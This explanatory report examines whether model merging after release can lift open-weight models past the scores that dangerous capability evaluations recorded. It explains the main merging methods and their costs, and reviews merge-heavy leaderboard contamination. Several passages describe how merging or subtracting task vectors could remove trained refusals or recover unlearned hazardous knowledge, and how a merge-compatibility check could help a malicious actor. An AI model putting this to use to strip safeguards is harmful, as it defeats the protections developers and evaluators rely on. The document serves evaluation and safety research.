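# Can model merging after release exceed what dangerous capability evaluations measured?

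## What is an elicitation gap, and why might merging open one?

Model merging makes a new AI model out of existing ones. Someone combines the numbers inside two or more trained models by simple arithmetic and saves the result, a *merge*, as a separate model. This requires no training and costs almost nothing, and anyone can do it with models whose developers have put the numbers online. The developers or a government institute may have tested the original models for dangerous abilities, such as writing working cyberattacks, but those tests measured the models as they were at the time. A merge that someone else makes later is a different model, and quite possibly nobody has tested it.

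A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The model's *weights* are the numbers by which the calculation multiplies its inputs at each step. Training sets them through a huge number of small adjustments that each make the predictions slightly better. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has three trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The same weights store facts, skills and the habit of refusing certain requests, so changing them can affect any of these.

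Training on this scale is expensive, so developers tend to build several versions of a model from one starting point, called the *base model*. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The Chinese company Z.ai built both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on one base of 700 billion weights, and according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company credits the whole improvement between them to additional training on top of that base. A shared base matters for merging because the usual methods work on models that descend from the same one.

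An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users can access it only through an interface the developer controls. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publication is irreversible. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weakness or withdraw the model, but publishing the weights removes those options.

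### What the tests measure

A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model could give material help with serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a typical one for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the model's weights and ran the model on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. For each vulnerability, the model receives a flawed copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen markers record how far the attack gets, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the available markers, while Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, reached 57.2%.

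Results like these feed into decisions about release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of critical software because of its offensive cyber capabilities. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of further testing and hardening on similar grounds, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights had come out, too late to influence the release. UK AISI and CAISI were quicker with Kimi K3. Their joint assessment describes the weights as not yet released and places the model well below the newest closed models on cyber tasks.

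### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that fails a task in a test might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more attempts. *Elicitation* is the work evaluators do to find that better set-up. Even a small change to the prompt can affect scores. CAISI ran its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which does little more than tell the model how to lay out its answer. Without that prompt, the same weights scored 5–10% lower on the same questions. AISI made no special effort at elicitation in its cyber tests of open-weight models, and it says its figures probably slightly understate what those models can do.

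The bound holds for performance on the test, but only loosely for the skill the test is meant to measure. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data, can push a score above the model's real ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished benchmark. Contamination would produce that pattern, though other things could too. A recorded score can therefore be too low or too high, and a higher score after release counts as a gain in ability only if it reflects more than better recall of the questions.

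AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods that evaluators try: prompts that encourage planning, access to tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, software that guides the model through a task in steps, and teams of model copies that criticise each other. None of these changes the model's weights. They fairly imitate what an outsider can do with a closed model, but not with an open-weight model, whose weights an outsider can alter. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) concludes that tests which vary only the input cannot measure the realistic risk from open-weight models. It adds that Meta reported no attempts to alter the model itself in its accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open-weight.

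*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that improve a model after training and compared them by their *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with an amount of computation C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with a larger amount C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion weights fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was above 20, while the fine-tuning took roughly 0.1% as much computation as the smaller model's original training.

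Most of the techniques in the survey scored above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and put little weight on any single estimate, but the general size of the effect led them to suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one that evaluators consider hazardous, to leave room for later improvement. Their five categories were tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's work), selection among answers, and better fine-tuning data. Merging is not one of the five, but the argument still applies to it because it is cheaper than fine-tuning and can use training that somebody else has already paid for.

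### The gap, defined

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the best score that a realistic user could reach and the score that the evaluation recorded. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, in knowledge of the subject and in access to computing power, so the figure means little until somebody says which user, with what resources. For an actor *a* with resources *r*:

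$$G(a, r) = S^{*}(a, r) - S_{\text{recorded}}$$

Here $S^{*}(a, r)$ is the best score the actor can get on the same test, marked the same way, starting from the released model.

Suppose evaluators give a model 100 cyber tasks, and it completes 40. The developer's policy treats a score of 55 as too dangerous to publish, so it publishes the weights. A hobbyist with a cleverer prompt gets the model to 43, an elicitation gap of 3. A criminal group with rented hardware merges it with other public models, tries a few dozen combinations and reaches 57, a gap of 17. The release decision was sound with respect to the hobbyist but not the criminal group. If the evaluators had tried harder and recorded 54, the group's gap would have been only 3, with no change in the model. The gap depends on the thoroughness of the test as much as on the model, and merging widens it only if merging raises the score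 more than the evaluators' own methods did.

The date of an evaluation also matters, because even a thorough evaluator can only test merges with models that already exist. Prompts and tools improve over time, but the supply of models to merge with changes more abruptly, whenever a developer publishes a new one. CAISI reported on GLM-5.2 in July 2026, so it could not have tried a merge with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai did not announce until August.

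A merge adds danger only when it outperforms everything already available to the same people. Suppose one of the models the criminals merged could already complete 60 of the tasks alone. The merge, at 57, would still exceed the tested model's score, and the elicitation gap would still be 17, but the criminals would have done better to use the stronger model by itself.

### Refusals, suppressed knowledge and new skills

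Merging can raise a score on a dangerous task in three different ways, and they have different consequences for the evaluation.

Merging can remove refusals. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and evaluations count a refused task as a failure even if the model could have completed it. Merging can also recover a suppressed capability. Some developers try to strip hazardous knowledge out of a trained model, which is called unlearning, but the knowledge is often hidden rather than gone. With a little fine-tuning, Che and colleagues recovered most of it in nearly every unlearned model they tested. Finally, merging can add a capability that the tested model never had, by bringing in what another model learnt in training.

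Suppose that in the invented example the model had refused 12 tasks it could complete, and its developer had suppressed the knowledge needed for 4 more. The group's merge removed the refusals and added a new skill that let the model complete 5 other tasks.

| Effect of the merge (invented figures) | Score | Gain over a test with refusals in place (40) | Gain over a test without refusals (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
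| Removes refusals only | 52 | 12 | 0 |
| Removes refusals and recovers suppressed knowledge | 56 | 16 | 4 |
| Removes refusals and adds a new skill | 57 | 17 | 5 |

If the evaluators tested a version of the model without refusals, their score already included any capability that removing refusals could release. A merge can then exceed that score only by recovering or adding capability. In the example, the few points gained this way are enough to raise the model's score from 52 to above the developer's limit of 55.

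Real evaluations fall somewhere between the two columns. When CAISI measured capabilities, it switched off the external filters around the closed models, but it left every model's trained refusals in place and tested no version with them removed. This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score of 21.4%, since the model refused nothing in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. A merge that only removed refusals would leave that score about the same. By contrast, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on the model. For a model like that, a low score with refusals in place is almost no evidence of low ability.

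Suppressed knowledge is the easier of the remaining problems, at least in principle, because the developer can also test the model as it was before the suppression, which gives a fair idea of how much could be recovered. For skills that come from elsewhere, no earlier version sets a limit. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base, but CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, while ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) gives 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The comparison is rough, because CAISI used its own version of the test and the higher figure comes from the model's launch. Still, the older model's score was plainly not a ceiling for their shared base. Z.ai achieved the gain through extensive training, which does not show that merging could have done the same.

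### Who can merge, and what they have to work with

To merge a model, a person needs a copy of its weights. Anyone with enough storage can download the weights of an open-weight model, but only the developer, or someone who steals them, has the weights of a closed one. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through an interface, but the weights stay on the company's machines, so customers cannot merge them with another model's. How much merging matters for public safety therefore depends on how capable open-weight models are.

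The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best publicly available closed models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that a publicly available closed model had reached the same general score 93 days earlier. For Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days. Companies may have had unreleased models at those levels sooner, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best private systems.

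General scores are an imperfect guide to danger, and open-weight models seem to lag somewhat further behind closed ones on cyber tasks. In AISI's tests in the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four to seven months earlier; through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. AISI and Barry compared the models more or less as their developers published them, so none of these figures allows for what a merge might add.

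Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, report that the model can build complete cyber exploits without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. Refusals that weak can be bypassed without a merge. GLM-5.3's reported score of 54.4% on ExploitBench is also within three points of what CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too risky for general release in the spring. Even a small gain in capability from merging could matter for an open-weight model so close to that level.

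## How does weight arithmetic work, and what does it cost?

Fine-tuning changes the values of a model's weights but usually leaves their number and arrangement alone. Anyone who has the weights from before and after can therefore subtract one set from the other and get a complete record of what the training changed. This record is the *task vector*. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the base model and $\theta_i$ for those of a version fine-tuned from it, then

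$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

Most merging methods add task vectors, or edited versions of them, back to the base. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, give the general formula for a merge of $T$ parents:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lambda_i \tau_i$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a *merge coefficient*, which sets how much of one parent's change goes into the merge.

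Suppose a base model has only two weights, (1.0, 2.0). One developer fine-tunes it on programming and gets (1.4, 2.0). Another fine-tunes it on chemistry and gets (1.0, 1.7). The task vectors are (0.4, 0) and (0, −0.3), and the merge depends on the coefficient:

| Coefficient on both task vectors | Calculation | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (average of the parents) | (1.0 + 0.20, 2.0 − 0.15) | (1.2, 1.85) |
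| 1 (sum of both changes) | (1.0 + 0.40, 2.0 − 0.30) | (1.4, 1.7) |
| 1.5 (extrapolation) | (1.0 + 0.60, 2.0 − 0.45) | (1.6, 1.55) |

The average is an interpolation halfway between the two parents. The sum applies both changes at full strength. With a coefficient of 1.5, the merge moves each weight further from the base than either developer's training did.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) traces this approach, called *task arithmetic*, to a 2023 paper by Ilharco and colleagues. Hitit et al. point out that a coefficient can also be negative, which subtracts a task vector and makes the model worse at that task. In principle, the same subtraction could remove a safeguard added by fine-tuning.

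### From averages to sign conflicts

Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the others. Averaging began as a way to use the versions that would be discarded. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the versions' weights and called the result a soup. Running all the versions and pooling their answers also tends to improve accuracy, but it multiplies the compute needed, whereas a soup takes no more compute to run than one model.

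Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text, to classify the same kind of image. Averaging the weights of all 72 produced a model slightly less accurate than the best single version, because some fine-tuning settings had worked badly. They then made a "greedy soup" by starting from the best version and adding the others one at a time, keeping each only if the average did not get worse on images they had set aside. The greedy soup used five of the 72 versions and was more accurate than the best single version.

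Those versions had all learnt the same task. When the parents have learnt different things, plain averaging dilutes what each one learnt. With eight parents, each change is merged at one-eighth strength. Task arithmetic avoids this by letting the user choose a larger coefficient, but it works less well when two parents have changed the same weight.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of interference. The first comes from unimportant changes, which make up most of a task vector. Across eleven fine-tuned models, keeping only the largest 20% of changes and resetting the rest to the base's values left performance about the same. In a merge, the unimportant changes still count towards the average and shrink a change that another parent needs. The second kind, also common, occurs when one parent has raised a weight that another has lowered, so the changes partly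 cancel. Yadav and colleagues found these conflicts even between two parents, and found more as they added parents.

The TIES method first trims each task vector to its largest changes. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes, takes the sign of the total, and averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose three parents changed a weight by +0.60, −0.20 and +0.01. A plain average gives about +0.14, less than a quarter of the first parent's change. TIES drops the 0.01 as too small, gets a positive total, leaves out the −0.20 and keeps +0.60. The merged model keeps the first parent's full change but loses the second parent's, along with any skill that depended on it.

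*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents DARE, a method that sets a random fraction $p$ of the changes in a task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.9$, one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size, so the expected change to each weight stays the same. Two task vectors thinned this way overlap on only about 1% of the weights, which limits conflicts between them. Most of the models tested could lose 90% of their changes with little effect on their scores, and a mathematics model with 70 billion weights could lose 99%.

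Yu and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities the base model already had. If that were right, merging fine-tuned versions of one base could bring out hidden abilities but add few new ones. Their evidence is that performance collapsed when they deleted a tenth of a model's full weights, rather than a tenth of the changes made by fine-tuning. This shows that the model depends on the base's weights, but small changes to those weights could still add a new skill.

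SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, corrects a geometric side effect of averaging. The average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. For two vectors of equal length at right angles, it has only 71% of their length. SLERP follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line:

$$\theta(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\theta_1 + \frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\theta_2$$

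Here $\varphi$ is the angle between the two sets of weights, and $t$ runs from 0 at the first model to 1 at the second. Two models fine-tuned from the same base usually differ so little that the angle between their full weights is tiny and the arc is almost a straight line, so SLERP should give nearly the same merge as a plain average.

Soups have a different drawback, which is that somebody has to fine-tune dozens of versions. Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, make do with two. They fine-tuned CLIP 50 times, changing only the random seed, and found that all 50 results lay at almost exactly the same distance from a common centre. Averages of several versions lay closer to the centre and were more accurate. To estimate the centre from only two versions, Jang and colleagues use the base model as a third point. Their merge consists of the two versions' average, with a share $t$, and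 the base, with the remaining share:

$$t = \frac{2\cos\varphi}{1+\cos\varphi}$$

This time $\varphi$ is the angle between the two task vectors, measured separately in each layer. At 60 degrees the average makes up two-thirds of the merge. At 90 degrees it makes up none of it, and the method returns the base model unchanged. The task vectors in the two-weight example are at right angles, so Model Stock would lose both the programming and the chemistry. When Hitit and colleagues merged real language models fine-tuned for different purposes, the merges from Model Stock also stayed very close to the base. The method suits repeated runs of the same training but is a poor choice for combining skills.

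### Searching for recipes and rearranging layers

These methods leave settings to choose, such as the coefficients or the share of changes to keep. *Evolutionary search* automates the choice. A program makes a batch of random recipes, builds and tests the merged models, keeps the best recipes, varies them slightly to make the next batch, and repeats. It relies only on the models' scores and doesn't compute gradients, which training uses to work out how to adjust each weight.

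*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) extended the search from coefficients to the order of a model's layers. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its output to the next. The search keeps every layer's weights fixed and changes the route through the layers, so a layer in model A may pass its output to a layer in model B. Two models with 32 layers each offer 64 layers to choose from at every step, so there are about $10^{108}$ possible routes of 60 steps. To shrink the search, the researchers put the layers in a fixed sequence, repeated the sequence a few times, and let the search decide only whether to use or skip each layer. With two copies of the sequence, this leaves 128 yes-or-no choices, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$ routes. An evolutionary search can handle that many because it needs to try only a tiny sample of them.

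People also rearrange layers by hand. They usually use MergeKit, a free toolkit presented in *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), and have made thousands of merges with it. The user writes a short file that names the models and the method. *LLMTailor* (2026) describes an option called "passthrough", which splits models by layer and recombines the pieces without retraining. The file can use the same block of layers twice, so the merged model can be larger than any of the originals.

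There is little theory for predicting which rearrangements will work. *Black-Box Optimization of Mixed Binary-Continuous Variables* (2026) notes that nobody had formally analysed the structure of this search problem, which makes it hard to understand why some approaches succeed and others fail. An evaluator has to build and test such a merge to find out what it can do.

### Why a shared base matters

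It is surprising that weight arithmetic works, because a network's output is not simply proportional to its weights, and the average of two good models could easily be useless. The usual explanation starts from the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are. If every possible setting of the weights is a point in a landscape and the loss is its height, training moves a model downhill. Models fine-tuned from the same base tend to end up in the same valley, and the loss stays low along a straight line between them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, measure this with the *loss barrier*, the highest loss along the line minus the loss of the worse of the two models. When the barrier is close to zero, the models have *linear mode connectivity*.

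Wortsman and colleagues mapped a slice of this landscape through the original CLIP and two fine-tuned versions, and found the lowest error between the two fine-tuned versions. But they found barriers between some pairs of models, mainly when they fine-tuned with a high learning rate, which makes each training step larger and can move a model far from its starting point.

Distance also appears in a bound that Song and Zheng give for the average of two trained models:

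$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) \le \frac{K}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $K$ limits how sharply it can curve. Halving the distance between the parents cuts the possible damage to a quarter, and models with a shared base are usually close together. But the bound only limits how much worse the merge can be than the parents' average loss on one task, and doesn't guarantee any gain. If only one parent has learnt chemistry, the other's loss on chemistry is high, so the merge can be much worse than the chemistry parent and still satisfy the bound.

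Merging can combine different skills only if each task vector affects its own task and leaves the others nearly unchanged. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) call this *weight disentanglement* and identify it as the crucial factor in models that handle images and text. They found that merges became significantly less accurate when they replaced the networks with approximations whose outputs change in proportion to changes in the weights. This means the success of merging isn't fully explained by fine-tuning making such small changes to the weights that the network responds in proportion and the effects of two task vectors add up.

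Networks trained separately from scratch are much harder to merge because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Suppose the first unit in one network responds to verbs and the second to numbers, while another network has them the other way round. Averaging the weights produces two units that each respond partly to verbs and partly to numbers, which the later layers can't use. Song and Zheng calculate that a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units has $(n!)^L$ equivalent arrangements, so two separately trained networks will practically never match by chance. Fine-tuning from a common base mostly preserves each unit's role.

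Some methods match up the networks' units before averaging, but the networks still need compatible layouts. Nobody can simply average GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than four times as many weights.

Even a closely related model can be the wrong base. The programming model WizardCoder-Python comes from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 after further training on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code-related data. Yu and colleagues found that WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When they used Llama 2 as the base and had DARE drop just 10% of the changes, the model's score on a programming test fell from 63% to zero. The same problem could affect today's strongest open-weight models. If the additional training behind GLM-5.3 moved its weights far enough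 from GLM-5.2's, DARE would probably fail on that pair, though plain averaging might still work.

### When merges collapse

Models from the same base can also merge badly. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) took eight base models with 300 million to 14 billion weights and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of eight language tasks. They merged the eight specialists from each base with five methods and measured how far the merged model fell short of each specialist on that specialist's task.

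Every method lost, on average, at least 13% of the specialists' performance on every base model. For the smallest Llama model, the loss was 17.3% with plain averaging, 17.5% with SLERP, 17.6% with task arithmetic, 21.8% with TIES and 57.0% with DARE. Averaging and SLERP had similar losses, as we would expect from the geometry. TIES and DARE did worse on this model than the simpler methods they were meant to improve on.

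The damage varied widely between tasks. When Cao and colleagues averaged eight versions of the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, accuracy at judging whether a text was positive or negative fell from 97.1% to 95.1%. On WNLI, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it fell from 84.5% to 12.7%. WNLI has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and forgetting the task cannot alone explain the drop. Perhaps the merged model answered in a format that the marking did not accept.

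Cao and colleagues call this kind of failure *merging collapse*, and they found that it depends far more on the tasks than on the method. In their statistical test, the differences between tasks were highly significant, but the differences between methods were not significant (p = 0.575). They repeated the experiment on another model, Mistral-7B, with 25 random groups of eight small fine-tunes. In about two-thirds of the groups, the score on at least one task fell by more than 30%.

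These results challenge the idea behind TIES, that the losses come from conflicting changes to individual weights. Cao and colleagues merged all 28 possible pairs from one set of eight specialists and compared the losses with four measures of conflict between the task vectors, including how often the signs disagreed. None of the four significantly predicted the losses. The distance between the models' *hidden states*, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes a text, predicted them for every method except DARE.

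This distance limits how closely a merge can match both parents. If the parents' hidden states are a distance $\Delta$ apart, any merge is at least $\Delta/2$ from one of them, so its squared error for that parent is at least $\Delta^2/4$, whatever method produced it. The limit doesn't apply directly to test scores, because a model can tolerate some error in its hidden states and still answer correctly. But the measure was useful in practice. It needs only five examples from each task, and when Cao and colleagues used it to replace one badly matched task in a group, the worst loss in the group fell from 71% to 18%. Someone with harmful aims could use the same check to pick compatible parents.

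Merging collapse is less reassuring for safety than the average losses suggest. Cao and colleagues count every lost skill against a merge, but a person who wants one dangerous skill may not care about the others. In one of their groups, averaging cut the score on one task by 78% and raised the score on another by 17%. Eight parents are also harder to merge than two, although some pairs collapsed as well.

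### What a merge costs

Merging two parents with one shared coefficient takes five operations per weight: two subtractions to get the task vectors, one addition to combine them, one multiplication by the coefficient, and one addition to the base. For a model with 70 billion weights, this comes to $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ operations.

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token, two to run the model and four to calculate the corrections to its weights. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens therefore takes $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{7}$, or about $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, which is 12 million times as many as the merge.

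An ordinary processor can do the arithmetic for the merge in seconds, but reading and writing the files takes longer. At two bytes per weight, the computer has to read 420 gigabytes for the base and the parents and write 140 for the merged model, which takes about five minutes on a drive that moves two gigabytes a second. MergeKit can merge the models on a computer with limited memory and no graphics processor.

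Fine-tuning on this scale is not expensive either. A data-centre chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would finish the job in about three hours, although in practice several chips are needed to provide enough memory. Anyone who wants to use a 70-billion-weight model at a reasonable speed has to own or rent such hardware anyway. Saving computation is therefore a small part of merging's appeal. A larger part is that the user needs no training data and little skill in training.

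The figure for a single merge also leaves out the cost of finding a good recipe. Yang and colleagues note that results are highly sensitive to the coefficients. Trying ten values for each of two coefficients means testing 100 merges, and with eight coefficients it would mean 100 million. Most researchers avoid this by using one shared coefficient for all the task vectors, but they still have to test each value they try. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so a test of 500 questions with answers of 1,000 tokens each costs far more than the merge itself:

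| Step, for a model with 70 billion weights | Operations |
|---|---|
| Merge two parents once | 3.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Test one merge on 500 questions | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Test 60 merges on 500 questions | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Fine-tune on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

In this example, searching 60 recipes takes as much computation as the fine-tuning it was supposed to replace. Yang and colleagues similarly found that, with language models, searching for coefficients took longer than fine-tuning on the same small dataset, because the model built from each recipe had to generate its answers from scratch.

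Fine-tuning also generally gave better results. On nine image tasks, Yang and colleagues took merges made by four methods and fine-tuned them on the data that researchers normally use only to choose coefficients. Accuracy rose by 9 to 20 percentage points. Searching for coefficients did better only when they had very little data. Merging was still useful as a first step, because fine-tuning worked better when it started from a merge than from the base model. A capable attacker has no reason not to use both, so an evaluation that tries only merging could still leave an elicitation gap.

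Merging also relies on the computation used to train the parent models, which is easy to overlook. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 models before making a soup from five of them, and CLIP had already been trained before that. Someone who downloads models that other people have trained and published doesn't have to do or pay for any of this training. Whether the parents' training counts matters a good deal for laws that count the computation behind a model, because including it raises the total from trivial to enormous.

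## Do merged models outscore the models they were made from?

Merges have often ranked above their parents on public leaderboards. Some of that lead probably comes from leaked test questions, and some from luck, because people tried many merges and published the best. Controlled experiments have still found gains. Merging a dozen assorted fine-tuned models typically adds about one percentage point to the base model's average score, but a merge designed for a task that needed two skills beat its best parent by 22 points.

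### Merges on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face runs a large website where developers publish open-weight models. In 2023 it started a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Anyone could submit a model, which the company tested on six benchmarks and ranked by average score. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, more than two million people visited the leaderboard in ten months, so a high rank could bring an unknown developer a lot of attention.

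Merges began to crowd the top of the leaderboard in late 2023. Many of them combined fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, a small model. A user called ajibawa-2023 opened the discussion *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models* by complaining that developers put effort into fine-tuning a model, and then somebody else merged it with others and took the top place. Another user objected that small merges were outranking plainly better models ten times their size, but thought some merges were good because two fine-tuned models can cover each other's blind spots. By March 2024, *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* described the leaderboard as dominated by merges.

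Hugging Face decided against a separate ranking for merges, since some were of high quality. It introduced a "merge" label that developers applied to their own models, and later hid the labelled models by default. gate369, whose merges had reached first place several times, complained about this in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*. The merges now shared a filter with flagged and deleted models. The maintainers replied that it was almost impossible to know what a merge contained, because people were merging merges of merges and some of the earlier models no longer existed. They said that after a few rounds of merging, the results often had good benchmark scores that did not carry over to actual use.

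A hobbyist in the same discussion said that one fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, which scored 66.7, seemed about as good in practice as merges that scored around 76. This is one person's impression, but if it was right, the merges' lead of about nine points reflected no difference in ability.

### Contaminated ancestors

The main suspected cause was contamination. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, a user called rishiraj traced part of it to Marcoroni-7B-v3, a high-scoring model fine-tuned from a merge. One ancestor of that merge was una-cybertron, and Hugging Face had flagged a later version of that model for contamination. Users suspected that Marcoroni had learnt questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems. Marcoroni later disappeared from the site and Hugging Face never officially flagged it, but people had already used it in many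 other merges.

One of these was Marcoro14-7B-slerp, made by Maxime Labonne, who also wrote popular guides to merging. Its page, mlabonne's *Marcoro14-7B-slerp*, lists a GSM8K score of 70.89%. Other users traced its lineage through another fine-tuned model to two of Labonne's later merges, and one commenter thought hundreds of models might be affected. Labonne agreed that all of them should be flagged, said it was embarrassing to have accidentally spread contaminated models, and started again from cleaner parent models. But Labonne also thought the merges of the time performed better than the uncontaminated models.

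Contamination in the parents can explain why a merge scores high, but it doesn't by itself explain why a merge would outscore both parents. Some users suggested that merging combines small leaks of test answers from each parent. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and two parents can each solve the same 600 without having memorised the answers. One parent has also memorised the answers to 50 of the remaining questions, and the other has memorised a different 50. Both score 65%. A merge that kept everything would score 70%, although it would be no better than either parent at solving new problems. Merges usually lose some of what the parents learned, so the real effect would be smaller. Nobody in these discussions tested the idea.

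The developer of una-cybertron, fblgit, countered that a few leaked maths questions could not raise a model's score by two points on ARC, a separate science test. This is a fair point about any single leak, but other benchmarks had leaked too, and fblgit had an interest in the matter.

*ConStat*, by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, presents a method for detecting inflated scores without seeing the training data. It compares a model's score on a benchmark with its score on a similar test, such as a reworded version of the same questions, and uses 20 reference models to correct for any difference in difficulty. In the paper's illustration, a model that scores 60% on the similar test would be expected to score 37% on the original. It scores 72%, so 35 points are inflation.

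Dekoninck and colleagues found high levels of contamination in the top three models on the leaderboard. They also found it in several models trained by large developers, including the original Mistral 7B, so the problem is not limited to merges. But contamination in the base model cannot explain why a merge outscores its parents, because the merge and its parents all started with it.

### Harder tests, and the end of the leaderboard

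In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the six benchmarks. The best models had reached human-level scores on several of them. Questions from GSM8K and from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had also ended up in fine-tuning data. The new set included graduate-level science questions, the hardest problems from a collection of competition maths, and long logic puzzles such as murder mysteries. Some models moved up to 59 places in the ranking, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*.

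A few models that had done well on GSM8K scored almost zero on the new maths test. Memorised answers could explain this, but the new problems were also much harder and required a strict answer format. The first top ten contained no merges, but this is weak evidence because Hugging Face had begun with a hand-picked list of models.

Merges later ranked high on the new version of the leaderboard. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit complained that developers had submitted merges in the top 50 without labeling them as merges, but added that the example in question was not contaminated. Merges could evidently do well on harder and newer tests, though a high rank does not show that they outscored the models they were made from.

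Even these scores depended partly on how answers were marked. According to tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face re-marked 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because its software had rejected some correct maths answers over their formatting. The average score on the maths test rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. A merged model could therefore have outscored a parent just by formatting its answers the way the software expected.

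burtenshaw announced the leaderboard's retirement in a post in March 2025, and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it as archived, with more than 11,000 models evaluated. One commenter on the post complained that the remaining rankings covered only the big providers' models. If that is right, merges of today's strongest open-weight models may never get a public score.

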